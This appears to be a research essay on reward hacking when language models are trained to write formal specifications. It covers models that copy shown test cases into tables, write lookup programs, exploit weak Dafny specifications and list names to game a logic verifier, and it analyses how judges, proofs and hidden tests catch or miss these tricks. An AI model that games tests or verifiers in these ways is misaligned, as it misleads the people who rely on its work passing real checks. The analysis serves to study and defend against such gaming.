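The rows are also short. Wang and colleagues discard test cases that contain a list or string of more than 128 items, because Lean has to build each one item by item. One of their problems asks how many subsequences of a list consist of some 0s, then some 1s, then some 2s. For [0,1,2,2] the answer is 3, since the 0 and the 1 can go with either of the 2s or with both. An open table for the three test inputs would be

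```
(input = [0,1,2,2] → result = 3) ∧
(input = [2,2,0,0] → result = 0) ∧
(input = [0,1,2,0,1,2] → result = 7)
```

The paper's own postcondition takes about ten lines. It defines when a set of positions picks out such a subsequence, then requires the result to equal the number of such sets, modulo 10⁹ + 7. Lean can't run it directly because it ranges over arbitrary sets of numbers, so the postcondition needs about a dozen more lines for an executable version that goes through every subset of the positions. The table only compares lists and numbers, so Lean can evaluate it without extra code.

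Listing test cases in a table has an even greater advantage when the model seldom gets the general property right. Before reinforcement learning, the two models of Wang and colleagues wrote an acceptable specification in 10.1% and 18.7% of single attempts on the test problems. Many failures had more to do with Lean than with the problem. In an early version of the smaller model, 40.8% of the failed answers first went wrong by misusing a definition or theorem from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which a table hardly needs.

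The failures were also concentrated on certain problems. Over the whole reinforcement learning run, about 18% of the smaller model's specification attempts, including repairs of earlier ones, got the full reward. If the chance of full reward had been the same on every problem, all 16 attempts in a group would have failed about 4% of the time. Instead, this happened in 47% of the groups (37% for the larger model). Partial credit still ranks the attempts in most of these groups, but none of them gets more than 0.4, so a table of test cases that managed to get the full reward of 1 would score far higher than the rest.

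### Why a small model may find the table first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that a model produces. Suppose that, on some hard problem, a small model writes a table in 2% of its attempts and the correct property in 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible when the table copies text from the prompt. About 15% of groups of eight attempts would then contain at least one table, and about 1.6% would contain at least one correct property. The model would probably receive rewards for several tables before it wrote the property once.

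GRPO adds to the imbalance by giving rarer successes a larger advantage. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.6, whereas each success gets 1 if half the group succeeds. The push towards the table is therefore strongest on the problems where the model is least able to state the property. Once both kinds of answer have appeared, their equal rewards do not restore the balance, because GRPO still strengthens the more common one more often.

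Copying also transfers between problems more easily than a property does, because turning the prompt's tests into rows works for every problem that comes with tests, while a condition that defines special subsequences is of little use for a problem about prime numbers. A larger model should be less prone to copying, since it writes correct properties more often, but Wang and colleagues removed the judges only for their 9-billion-parameter model, so their experiment can't confirm this.

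This reasoning applies to single problems that are hard for the model, so it also doesn't predict when the model will turn to listing cases across a whole training run. On easier problems, the model may well find the correct property first. In the run without judges, the model got better at writing real specifications for about 100 training steps before its results on the test problems began to fall.

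## What training runs have measured

Wang and colleagues removed the judges from the training recipe to find out what the judges contribute. They started from their 9-billion-parameter model after supervised training and used the same problems, problem order and random seed as the full recipe. The only change was that every answer that passed its test cases earned the top reward. They evaluated the model every 25 steps up to step 150, about a third of the full run.

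### Reward and quality move apart

The reward rose throughout training, and in steps 141 to 150, 84.7% of the specification attempts on training problems earned the top reward. The researchers also used 300 problems kept out of training, where a specification counts as correct only if it passes the tests and the judges approve it. The share of single attempts that succeeded on these problems (pass@1) rose from 10.1% at the start to 35.8% at step 100, then fell to 31.6% at step 125 and 20.0% at step 150. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to copied test cases.

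*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, treats rising reward with falling correctness as the signature of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. In the full recipe, 38.5% of the 9-billion-parameter model's training attempts passed every check during the last 40 steps, which was lower than its final pass@1 of 58.6% on the held-out problems. The training problems come mostly from other contest sites and may be harder, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But in the run without judges, the training figure was more than four times the held-out one.

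Most of the shortfall came from specifications that one judge classed as tautological, which rose from 1.9% of the held-out attempts at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. If all of these passed the tests, as the order of the checks suggests, about 79% of the attempts at step 150 passed (the 58.8% plus the 20.0% that were fully correct). That is close to the 84.7% on the training problems.

However, the tautological class includes correct recursive definitions like `MaxOf` as well as specifications that copy test cases, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. A model that had only started to write algorithms as specifications would also have scored badly with this judge, even if its specifications were right for every input. Separating the two possibilities requires a score that doesn't depend on the judges, and a comparison between tests the model can read (shown tests)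 and tests it can't (hidden tests).

### Scores with shown and hidden tests

Ye and colleagues' benchmark, Verina, allows this comparison. Its scorer tries to prove that a generated specification agrees with a reference specification and, if it finds no proof, compares the two on the benchmark's test cases. The scorer has no judge to reject a specification that computes the answer. Wang and colleagues scored each checkpoint twice, once with test cases in the prompt and once without them, when the prompt told the model to derive its own from the problem description.

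The table gives pass@1 in percent, and the gap is the difference between the two Verina columns.

| Run | Step | Held-out problems | Verina, tests shown | Verina, tests hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 10.1 | 37.3 | 34.9 | 2.4 |
| Without judges | 50 | 15.1 | 46.7 | 48.9 | −2.2 |
| Without judges | 75 | 26.3 | 63.0 | 55.3 | 7.7 |
| Without judges | 100 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 11.6 |
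| Without judges | 125 | 31.6 | 82.1 | 63.9 | 18.2 |
| Without judges | 150 | 20.0 | 88.4 | 52.0 | 36.4 |
| Full recipe | 70 | 21.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 0.3 |
| Full recipe | 140 | 34.9 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 4.4 |
| Full recipe | 210 | 46.7 | 84.8 | 73.4 | 11.4 |
| Full recipe | 434 (end) | 58.6 | 87.0 | 73.7 | 13.3 |

A specification that states the general property or computes the answer correctly passes whether or not the prompt shows the tests. A table of test cases passes only if the model can read the cases in the prompt. Otherwise the model has to make up cases, and the table fails on the benchmark's other inputs. Copying test cases therefore raises the score only when the prompt shows the tests. If the model writes tables where it used to write real specifications, its score with hidden tests falls.

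Between steps 125 and 150, the score with shown tests rose by 6.3 points while the score with hidden tests fell by 11.9. A shift towards correct algorithms would not have caused that fall, because the scorer accepts them. The fall is also large for a benchmark of 189 problems, where the standard error of a single score is at most about 3.6 points.

A widening gap is weaker evidence of copying when the score with hidden tests is still rising. Tests also resolve ambiguities in the problem description, so seeing them helps even a model that doesn't copy them. GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier model that Wang and colleagues did not train, has a gap of 43 points. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the full recipe, including the judges, its gap grew from 2.3 points at step 20 to 19.6 at step 120, but its score with hidden tests also rose, from 23.0% to 54.2%. That model may have become better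 at using the tests to interpret the description, or it may have copied a little in ways the judges missed. In the run without judges, by contrast, the model lost an ability it had shown 25 steps earlier.

The full recipe also used prompts with tests, and its score with hidden tests rose from 67.3% at step 140 to 73.4% at step 210. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model had grown used to prompts with tests and did worse when they were missing. Wang and colleagues also trained one variant without running the tests and another without practice at repairing failed answers. Both variants' scores with hidden tests rose at every checkpoint, reaching 69.0% and 73.8% at step 150.

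Comparison with the full recipe gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to copying. The full recipe's gap was 4.4 points after a similar number of training problems and 11.4 points at step 210. If honest use of the tests accounts for that much of the 36.4-point gap in the run without judges, 25 to 32 points remain. This suggests that at step 150, roughly a quarter to a third of the model's attempts on Verina succeeded only because it copied the tests in the prompt. The estimate assumes that honest use of the tests adds about the same number of points in both runs, which no one has checked.

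### When the problem became visible

At step 100, the model trained without the judges scored slightly higher than the one trained with the full recipe. It had reached 35.8% on the held-out problems after drawing 3,030 training problems, while the full recipe had reached 34.9% after drawing 4,162. In writing code, it scored 67.0% against 65.0%. A team that stopped there might have concluded that the judges were unnecessary.

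The gap on Verina was already 11.6 points by then, compared with 4.4 for the full recipe at step 140. But a gap of that size would not have been a reliable warning, because the full recipe later reached a similar one without collapsing. The score on the held-out problems, which includes the judges' verdicts, gave an earlier sign of trouble. It had dropped by step 125, when the score with hidden tests was still at its peak of 63.9%. Perhaps the model first moved towards specifications that compute the answer, many of them correct, and only later towards copying. This is a guess, because the checkpoints are 25 steps apart and there is no breakdown of the tautological class.

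The damage on Verina was mostly limited to specifications. The same run also trained the model to write programs, and at step 150 these passed 87.7% of attempts with shown tests and 81.5% with hidden tests, a gap of 6.2 points. But on the held-out problems, where a judge also inspects the programs, the code score fell from 67.0% at step 100 to 54.8% at step 150. By step 100, the model was much better at code than at specifications, so it may have had less to gain from copying.

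### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The comparison uses one model size and one random seed. The standard error above accounts only for the choice of benchmark problems, not for variation between training runs. A run with a second seed might reach the same point at step 100, at step 300, or not at all before the run ends. The 27-billion-parameter model has no matching run.

It is also unclear which protections the experiment removed. If every answer that passed the tests really earned the top reward, the experiment removed both the judges and the rule that gives zero for special-casing or copying the tests. In that case, the judges might not be needed if the rule stayed. If the rule was still on, the model got around it in a large share of its attempts, so the rule must miss many kinds of copying.

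The variant that never ran the tests was rewarded according to whether its answer compiled and the judges' assessment of it. After 4,111 training problems, it scored 65.1% on Verina with hidden tests, close to the full recipe's 67.3% after 4,162. It was further behind on the held-out problems, at 24.3% against 34.9%. For this model, leaving out the tests slowed learning, while leaving out the judges eventually reversed it. Removing the tests also removed the incentive to fit them, which may be why the gap on Verina never exceeded 8 points in that run.

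### How often the full recipe caught copying

In the full recipe, the rule against special-casing and copying caught 0.17% of the larger model's specification attempts (about 430) and 0.08% of the smaller model's (about 180). For code, it caught 0.66% of the larger model's attempts (about 740) and 1.41% of the smaller model's (about 1,580), which is about 18 times the smaller model's rate for specifications.

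Models sometimes copy test cases into code without any reward for doing so. Wang and colleagues used prompted models to build their dataset, and a judge found that 15 of the 3,667 programs that had passed all their tests (about 0.4%) simply returned stored outputs for the tested inputs. That is not far below the rate for the larger model in training, although the two rates have different denominators.

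The low rates for specifications have at least three possible explanations. The models may seldom have tried to copy, the penalty may have trained the habit away early, or the checks may have missed most cases. An average over a whole run can't distinguish between these, but a rate for each stage of training would help, as would a run where the rule recorded copying without penalizing it. The run without judges makes the first explanation less convincing, at least for the smaller model, because the same starting model went on to copy when the reward allowed it.

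The rates are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues assign each attempt to exactly one outcome. An attempt that contained a table of copied cases but didn't compile may have counted as a compilation failure, as 38.7% of the smaller model's specification attempts did. A table that compiled and passed the tests may have counted as tautological, as another 8.46% did. The true share of attempts with copied cases could therefore be considerably higher than 0.08%.

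Without the rule, each of the roughly 610 specification attempts it caught would have been eligible for a higher reward.

### Evidence that training improved real specifications

With the judges in place, training on shown tests produced large gains on hidden ones. The smaller model's pass@1 on Verina rose from 34.9% before reinforcement learning to 73.7% at the end, and the larger model finished at 84.5%. The prompts in these evaluations contained no tests, so neither model could have reached its score by copying them. Wang and colleagues had also removed from the training data the problems that Verina links to, so memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation.

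Wang and colleagues put more weight on the smaller model's rise from 37.3% to 87.0%. They say Verina scores specifications on test cases that are not in the prompt, so they take the rise as evidence that the model learned to follow the problem description. But both scores come from the setting with tests in the prompt, and they also say that the specifications from the run without judges pass the test cases given in the prompt. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a model that copied the shown tests could not have reached 88.4% if the scoring tests used different inputs. The rise from 34.9% to 73.7% is safer evidence and still a large gain.

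Most of that gain came in the first half of training. Between step 210 and the end of the run, the smaller model's score with hidden tests rose only from 73.4% to 73.7%, while its score on the held-out problems, with tests in the prompt, rose from 46.7% to 58.6%. The later training therefore improved the model mainly on tasks like those it trained on. The judges had approved the specifications behind the larger increase, so a rise in the number of tables of test cases does not fully explain it. Some of the increase may reflect better use of the tests, or better Lean for the kinds of problems found on contest sites.

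A human review is consistent with this. Two reviewers examined 100 specifications from the final models that the tests and judges had accepted, and found no wrong postconditions. This makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of accepted specifications had one. The ten errors they found were preconditions that admitted too many inputs, whereas a precondition narrowed to the tested cases would admit too few. The review covered only accepted specifications, so it doesn't show how often the models wrote tables that the judges rejected.

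### Related results from other training runs

The run without judges appears to be the only published case in which a model trained on test results came to copy the tests into program specifications. The closest parallel concerns logical rules. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models facts about toy trains, such as the colour of each car, and told them which trains go east. The task is to write a general rule that explains the labels. For two trains, of which the first has a red car and goes east, a correct answer is

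```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
```

which means that a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to write `eastbound(train0).`, which names the train and says nothing about why it goes east. This works like a closed table, since every train that isn't on the list counts as not going east. A verifier that checks only the given labels accepts both answers.

The researchers also built a stricter verifier. It gives every train and car a new name, leaves the colours and other attributes unchanged, and applies the model's rule to the renamed trains. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything.

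They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in the verifier that set the reward, which had a maximum of 10. In the run with the simple verifier, the scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple verifier's score kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

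This experiment isolates the cause better than the one by Wang and colleagues, because a mechanical check does all the scoring, with no judge involved. In both experiments, the model made real progress before it turned to lists. The stricter score levelled off here, whereas the score with hidden tests fell in Wang and colleagues' run without judges. The levelling off would fit a model that lists names mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve and keeps using the rules it already finds. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one model size, and the answers are not program specifications.

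Helff and colleagues also tested released models and found 458 lists in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. This supports the idea that listing cases adds the most reward where a model seldom finds the general answer. A comparison of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models suggests that longer training also makes the lists more common. Olmo 3 produced none in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning, produced 13.

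*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' results on visible and held-out tests. It includes a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed in combination, so a gap between visible and held-out results does not always indicate copying. In the Dafny run described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the tasks supplied the specifications. Some of these specifications included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model learned to return the function's result. The model's answers quickly became short and nearly identical.

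Huang and colleagues trained models to write specifications without showing them the tests. They measured whether Dafny could prove that each generated specification was at least as strong as a reference that states a general property, a check that an open table would fail. On programs outside the training set, their 7-billion-parameter model passed this check in 5.9% of attempts, up from 2.9% before reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for passing the check itself reached only 3.0%. The test-based reward therefore produced more provably strong specifications, although the quality of most of the others remains unknown. The results don't separate the effect of hiding the tests from that of the verification gate.

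## What a proof requirement catches

Requiring a proof that a program meets its specification can expose a false specification if someone already trusts the program. If the model writes both the specification and the program, the proof shows only that they agree.

### Proofs about a trusted program

If P is a trusted program, a successful proof shows that

∀x (Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, P(x)))

This is like running an acceptance test on every input that the precondition admits, with P supplying the correct outputs. No finite set of tests can do that. For example, a postcondition under which no number is prime passes ten random acceptance tests with numbers from 1 to 100 about 6% of the time. A postcondition that is wrong for a single 32-bit integer would almost certainly pass a million random tests. The proof fails in both cases. As explained earlier, it also exposes closed tables and wrong defaults,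 but not open tables or narrowed preconditions.

If the trusted program has a bug, the proof requirement rules out a correct specification and allows one that accurately describes the bug. Huang and colleagues accept this limit because they want specifications that fit the program tightly, and they don't try to infer what its author wanted.

The gate can also withhold credit from correct specifications. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model produced answers that verified in only 10.4% of single attempts on the main evaluation programs. Some of the other answers may have contained correct specifications but lacked the invariants needed to prove them. During training, such an answer gets no credit for its tests.

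### Training without the gate

Huang and colleagues measured what the gate contributes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with verification removed from the reward. The model then received reward for code that compiled and for each wrong output that its specification rejected. Another variant kept verification but removed the tests. The table shows results for single attempts on 232 programs outside the training set.

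| Training | Wrong outputs rejected | Answers that verify |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model, no reinforcement learning | 17.80% | 1.72% |
| Full reward | 22.24% | 4.42% |
| Without tests | 19.11% | below 4.42% |
| Without verification | 29.42% | below 1.72% |

The rejection rate must include specifications that don't verify, because otherwise it couldn't be higher than the share of answers that verify.

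The model with the highest test score had the lowest share of answers that passed verification. Memorized test cases can't explain this, because the evaluation programs were new to the model.

A likelier explanation is that the tests contain only wrong outputs, so they never penalize a specification for being too strict. In the array example, `ensures m == 7` is false for most arrays, but it rejects all four wrong outputs (14, 100, 3 and 99). Without the verification gate, its reward is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.70. The full correct specification also gets 0.70, and the true but incomplete one that rejects three of the four gets 0.575. With the gate, `ensures m == 7` gets only 0.20, while the correct specification gets 1.0 if its proof succeeds.

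The ablation shows that a model can raise its score on a finite set of wrong outputs, even for new programs, while its specifications become less useful for verification. It doesn't show that every test-based reward needs a verification gate, because the gate in this design takes the place of acceptance tests. Wang and colleagues' tests include correct outputs, so they would reject `m == 7` even without a proof.

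Verification may also have fallen because taking it out of the reward removed the incentive to write loop invariants, so some of the specifications may have been true but unproved. Checking whether these specifications accept the programs' real outputs would help separate the two explanations. Huang and colleagues used such outputs to check the reference specifications while building the tests, but they don't report this check for the trained models.

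### Programs that call other methods

A proof can sometimes expose an open table when another method depends on it. Consider a counting sort, which sorts non-negative whole numbers by counting how often each one occurs. It calls `Largest` to find out how many counters it needs:

```
var m := Largest(a);
var count := new int[m + 1];
```

The sorting method then increases `count[a[i]]` for each position i. Dafny must prove that `a[i]` is a valid index, which requires `a[i] <= m`. If the specification of `Largest` is an open table, it doesn't constrain m for an untested array, so the proof of the sorting method fails.

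Huang and colleagues use this dependence to explain why rewarding stronger specifications also made more programs verify. Their main evaluation programs average 5.7 methods, compared with 2.2 in the training programs.

This protection covers only the properties the calling code needs. The counting sort never relies on m being an element of the array, so a postcondition that accepts 100 for [3,1,4,1,5] would still be strong enough. The model can also avoid the problem by narrowing the sorting method's precondition to the tested arrays. No other method in the program calls the outermost one, so nothing tests its specification this way.

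### Lookup programs for lookup specifications

When the model writes both the program and the specification, even a default table can pass. The program only has to look up the same answers:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures m == (if a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] then 5
                else if a[..] == [9,2] then 9
                else if a[..] == [7] then 7
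                else 0)
{
  if a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] { m := 5; }
  else if a[..] == [9,2] { m := 9; }
  else if a[..] == [7] { m := 7; }
  else { m := 0; }
}
```

In each of the proof's four cases, the program and the specification have the same value. Both also pass all the known tests, but the program returns 0 for [2,8,6].

When the program is trusted, the proof connects the specification to outputs known to be correct. Here, the outputs are known to be correct only for the three tested arrays. The proof shows that the program and specification agree on every array, but it adds no evidence that either matches what the user wanted.

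A proof requirement could even make lookup answers more common among those that earn a reward. The lookup program has no loop and needs no invariant, so it is much easier to verify than a real search for the largest element. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of a model's answers are lookup pairs and 90% of these verify, while only 10% of its other answers do. Lookup pairs would then make up about a third of the answers that verify.

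### Equivalence in both directions

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter requirement for Dafny programs and specifications that a model writes together. Its equivalence score requires Dafny to prove first that the program satisfies the specification, and then that the specification allows only the output that the program returns.

Their example is a method that returns the larger of two numbers a and b, with the postcondition `max >= a`. The first proof succeeds because the program satisfies the postcondition. For the second, a short script takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition, calls the method, and asserts that the value equals the method's result. This assertion fails for a = 3 and b = 5, because the postcondition allows 3 but the program returns 5.

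Since Dafny judges the call by the method's specification, the script really checks whether the specification allows at most one output for each valid input:

Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y) ∧ Post(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′

The first proof shows that the specification allows the program's output. If the specification allows no other output, it and the program describe the same function on inputs that satisfy the precondition.

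An open table fails this check because it allows both 8 and 6 for [2,8,6]. The default table allows exactly one output for every array, and the lookup program returns that output, so the table and program together get the equivalence score. The results below assume that some valid inputs are untested, that the trusted program is correct, and that Dafny finds every proof that exists.

| Specification | With a trusted program | With a program written to match it |
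|---|---|---|
| Open table | fails | fails |
| Closed table | fails | fails |
| Default table with a wrong default | fails | passes |
| Precondition admitting only tested inputs, with their correct outputs | passes | passes |
| Correct, with one output per input | passes | passes |
| Correct, with several outputs for some inputs | fails | fails |

The last row shows a drawback of the method. If a sorted list contains the same number twice, a binary search may return either position, and a specification that allows both fails the uniqueness check. The researchers' introductory example is a binary search, so it has this problem unless its specification rules out duplicates or determines which position to return.

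Zeng and colleagues write that the score has no false positives, meaning that it accepts only programs and specifications that match. The lookup pair is consistent with this claim because its program and specification do match. To check intent, they add a separate step that translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. A faithful translation of the default table would give the answer as 0 for nearly every array, which a user could easily recognize as wrong. In their experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place as judge.

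Their benchmark also shows how a proof requirement can favor weak specifications. They first had Claude 4 write detailed specifications that kept every condition in the problem statement, but most of these didn't lead to verified programs, so they added weaker, incomplete specifications that did. The benchmark has verified weak specifications for 2,389 problems and rigorously verified detailed ones for only 161.

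### Writing the parts in stages

If a model writes the program and specification together, it can respond to a failed proof by changing either one. Suppose the specification says that the result, m, is the largest element of an array, but the program returns the last element. Fixing the program takes a loop and an invariant. Deleting the clause that no element exceeds m is easier, and it leaves only the requirement that m be in the array, which the program already satisfies.

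Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent this when they used prompted models to build their dataset. A model first writes the precondition and postcondition, then a version of the postcondition that Lean can run, and finally the program. The pipeline freezes each part once it passes its checks, and a repair may change only the part that failed. This is meant to stop later parts from overfitting the test cases or weakening a specification that has already passed. For this reasoning, they cite ATLAS (Baksys and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for synthesizing verified Dafny code, and they report in their comparison that ATLAS proves that every program satisfies its specification.

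The repair instructions also require the model to leave the specification unchanged and report that no faithful repair exists if the only repair that compiles would weaken it. They warn about two changes that can look purely technical: restricting a general condition to a range that the problem doesn't mention, and replacing the condition with a computation that decides it. If a specification contradicts the tests, the run should fail.

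Once the pipeline has frozen a correct specification of the largest element, a lookup program can't satisfy it, because the program returns the wrong answer for [2,8,6]. But freezing doesn't protect the specification while the model is writing it. The model sees all the test cases at that point and could write a table of them instead. If the judges missed this, the pipeline would freeze the table, and a later lookup program could satisfy it.

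Repairs can also introduce errors without any pressure from a later part. In two problems, a judge correctly rejected a component, but the repair added a new mistake that only a human reviewer found.

### Proofs against weak specifications

A fixed specification can be too weak, as the training runs in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* show. In the first run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs for given specifications. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. The reward was 0 if the answer changed the specification's clauses or used constructs that bypass verification.

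The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, then fell to 53.9% by the end. The thesis's abstract calls this "verified reward", but the figure includes the partial credit for compiling. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of programs verified.

Some of these successes came from the weak or leaking specifications mentioned earlier. One task was about packing cowbells, but its postcondition required only a result of at least 0. The model wrote a program that returns 0 for every input, which verifies without solving the problem. In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed ab − a − b + 1, and the model's program called it. That program is correct for every valid input, but the model didn't have to work out the formula.

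The diagnosis is based on only five validation tasks whose outputs the training run logged. It shows that the model exploited some specifications, but not how much of the overall rise came from that.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new run on those tasks, the average held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%.

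The lower peak suggests that the filtered tasks were harder to exploit, but it doesn't measure how much exploitation the filter prevented, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the new set drew on more sources, and the model had to use a different output format. The fall after the peak needs another explanation, since the reward on the training tasks fell as well.

A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model that could revise each program after seeing the verifier's error messages. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract gives a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% appears to be the smaller model's final result.

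### Proofs between two versions of a specification

Wang and colleagues use a proof for another purpose, to link each postcondition, which they call declarative, to the executable version that Lean runs on the tests. The equivalence theorem says that the two agree for every valid input and every possible output:

∀x ∀y (Pre(x) ⇒ (Exec(x, y) = true ⇔ Post(x, y)))

Without this theorem, the test results are not evidence about the declarative version, because the tests never run it. A model could write a good executable postcondition and pair it with a declarative one that accepts everything. The reward doesn't require a proof of the theorem, so the LLM judges guard against such pairs during training. In the run without judges, the tests gave the model no incentive to write a correct declarative version.

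One reason to leave the theorem out of the reward is that proving it takes a lot of compute. When the dataset's executable postconditions needed their own definitions, a typical proof took 128,000 tokens and nearly eight minutes. About 40,000 specification attempts passed every check in the smaller model's training run. Simple automatic tactics might prove the theorem for a quarter of them, as they did for that model's final outputs. At 128,000 tokens each, the rest would take about 4 billion tokens.

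Wang and colleagues instead tried to prove the theorem after training, for one accepted specification per test problem. They succeeded for 251 of 253 specifications from the larger model and 246 of 248 from the smaller one, or 99.2% for both. Three of the four exceptions had a counterexample. The fourth used floating-point operations, which are opaque to Lean's logic, so Lean could neither prove nor refute the theorem.

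These results make it unlikely that the trained models often got two conflicting versions accepted. But the theorem doesn't prevent a model from writing the declarative postcondition as a table of test cases. Lean can usually derive the executable version from such a table automatically, and the two then agree by construction. In the dataset, this automatic derivation worked for 35.5% of problems, which needed no separate proof. The other problems needed a median of 112 lines of proof. A table can therefore meet the requirement more easily than many general specifications.

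A narrowed precondition can also hide a mismatch between two postconditions. Suppose the declarative postcondition correctly describes the largest element, while the executable one is a closed table, and they differ on [2,8,6]. If the precondition admits only the three tested arrays, it excludes [2,8,6], and the theorem becomes true.

Human review of the dataset's 300 test problems, together with the proof attempts, found 14 specification errors. In 9 of these cases, Lean had already accepted a proof of the equivalence theorem because both versions contained the same ordinary mistake. Prompted models wrote these specifications, so the 9 errors are not failures of the trained models and don't conflict with the 99.2% figure.

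The proof attempts exposed the other 5 errors, including 2 that the reviewer had missed. One was a problem of missing parentheses. The postcondition contained a condition of the form

```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

A reader would take this to mean that A and B are equivalent whenever i is less than n. Lean reads it as

```
∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B
```

As a result, the postcondition rejected every output. The tests had run only the executable version, so they couldn't detect the mistake.

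## What hidden tests can and cannot expose

A model can't copy test cases it can't read. Hidden tests also supply correct answers from a trusted source, which a proof about the model's own program doesn't do. But any finite set of tests can miss a fault, and the chance of missing it is easy to calculate.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a tester draws cases at random and that a specification gives the wrong verdict on a share e of them. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − e. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is

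(1 − e)ⁿ

A tester needs 299 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of cases, because 0.99ⁿ first drops to 0.05 or below at n = 299. Wang and colleagues use nine tests for each problem, which gives the same chance only for faults that affect about 28% of cases or more.

| Number of tests | Smallest fault found with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of cases |
| 9 | 28% |
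| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 93 | 3.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The figure for nine tests overstates what the tests can catch, because different faults need different tests. Only a wrong output can reveal a postcondition that is too loose, and each problem has only three wrong outputs, so the first row of the table applies to these faults.

The number of tests needed also depends on the form of the test-fitted specification. One fresh rejection test is enough to expose an open table. A default of `false` in the prime-number task is right three times in four, so exposing it takes about 11 fresh acceptance tests. For a near-table that wrongly accepts overly large outputs, the number depends on which wrong outputs the tester chooses. If one in ten of them is too large, 29 tests are enough. Any realistic number of random tests will probably miss a precondition that leaves out a single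 valid array.

Training can reinforce a faulty specification even if tests sometimes catch it. A fault that affects 10% of cases gets past nine random tests 39% of the time, and the model then receives the same test score as it would for a correct specification.

Adding tests can also make more correct specifications fail, because some tests are wrong. While preparing their training data, Wang and colleagues removed stored tests whose inputs broke the problem's rules. These were 1.1% of the tests from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 9.6% of those from AtCoder, another such site. A correct precondition would fail such a test because it rejects an input that the test treats as valid. Even if only one test in 1,000 is wrong, a suite of 299 would fail about 26% of correct specifications. Hiding a wrong test stops the model from writing an exception for it, but a correct specification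 still fails.

### Tests that overlap

The formula overstates the chance of exposing a table when the tests resemble each other. One problem in the benchmark of Ye and colleagues is to remove the element at a given index from an array. The acceptance test removes index 2 from [1,2,3,4,5] and expects [1,2,4,5]. The rejection tests pair the same input with [1,2,4], [2,2,4,5] and [1,2,4,4], each of which violates a different clause of the reference postcondition. These tests are good for finding a missing clause, but the three together are no better than one at exposing a table, because they share an input.

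Ye and colleagues made their rejection tests by altering acceptance tests, so the two often share inputs in the benchmark. Hiding only these wrong outputs, while showing the acceptance tests they came from, would not expose an open table. The hidden set needs wrong outputs for inputs that the visible tests don't include.

Tests can also all miss the same error. Wang and colleagues' test cases contain no list longer than 128 items, although some problems allow lists of 100,000. A precondition that wrongly limits lists to 1,000 items would pass any number of such tests, because e is zero for the cases the tester draws. The same happens if the person or model writing the tests overlooks the same special case as the model writing the specification.

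A tester who targets likely mistakes instead of sampling at random can find a rare fault with far fewer than 299 tests. The formula doesn't apply to this approach, because the chance of success depends on how well the tester guesses where specifications go wrong.

### Hidden tests in Verus-SpecGym

Agarwal and colleagues took their hidden tests from Codeforces, where a competitor can "hack" another's program by submitting an input meant to break it. If Codeforces marks the input invalid, it becomes a test for the precondition. If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, the input and the wrong answer become a rejection test for the postcondition. The official contest tests supply only valid inputs and correct outputs, so the rejection tests come mainly from hacks.

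The benchmark has 581 tasks. In each, an AI agent reads the contest problem and three sample tests, writes a specification in Verus, and can check it against the samples as often as its budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes allows. The hidden tests run only after the agent submits. The median task has 97 valid inputs, 12 invalid inputs, 93 correct outputs and 29 wrong outputs. If these were independent random draws, the 93 correct outputs would reliably expose a postcondition that rejects 3.2% of correct outputs, and the 29 wrong outputs would reliably expose one that accepts about 10% of wrong outputs.

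A specification succeeds only if it passes every test. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many specifications would succeed if the suite had no rejection tests:

| Model | Acceptance tests only | All tests | Share of the passing specifications that rejection tests eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
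| deepseek-v4pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| glm-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

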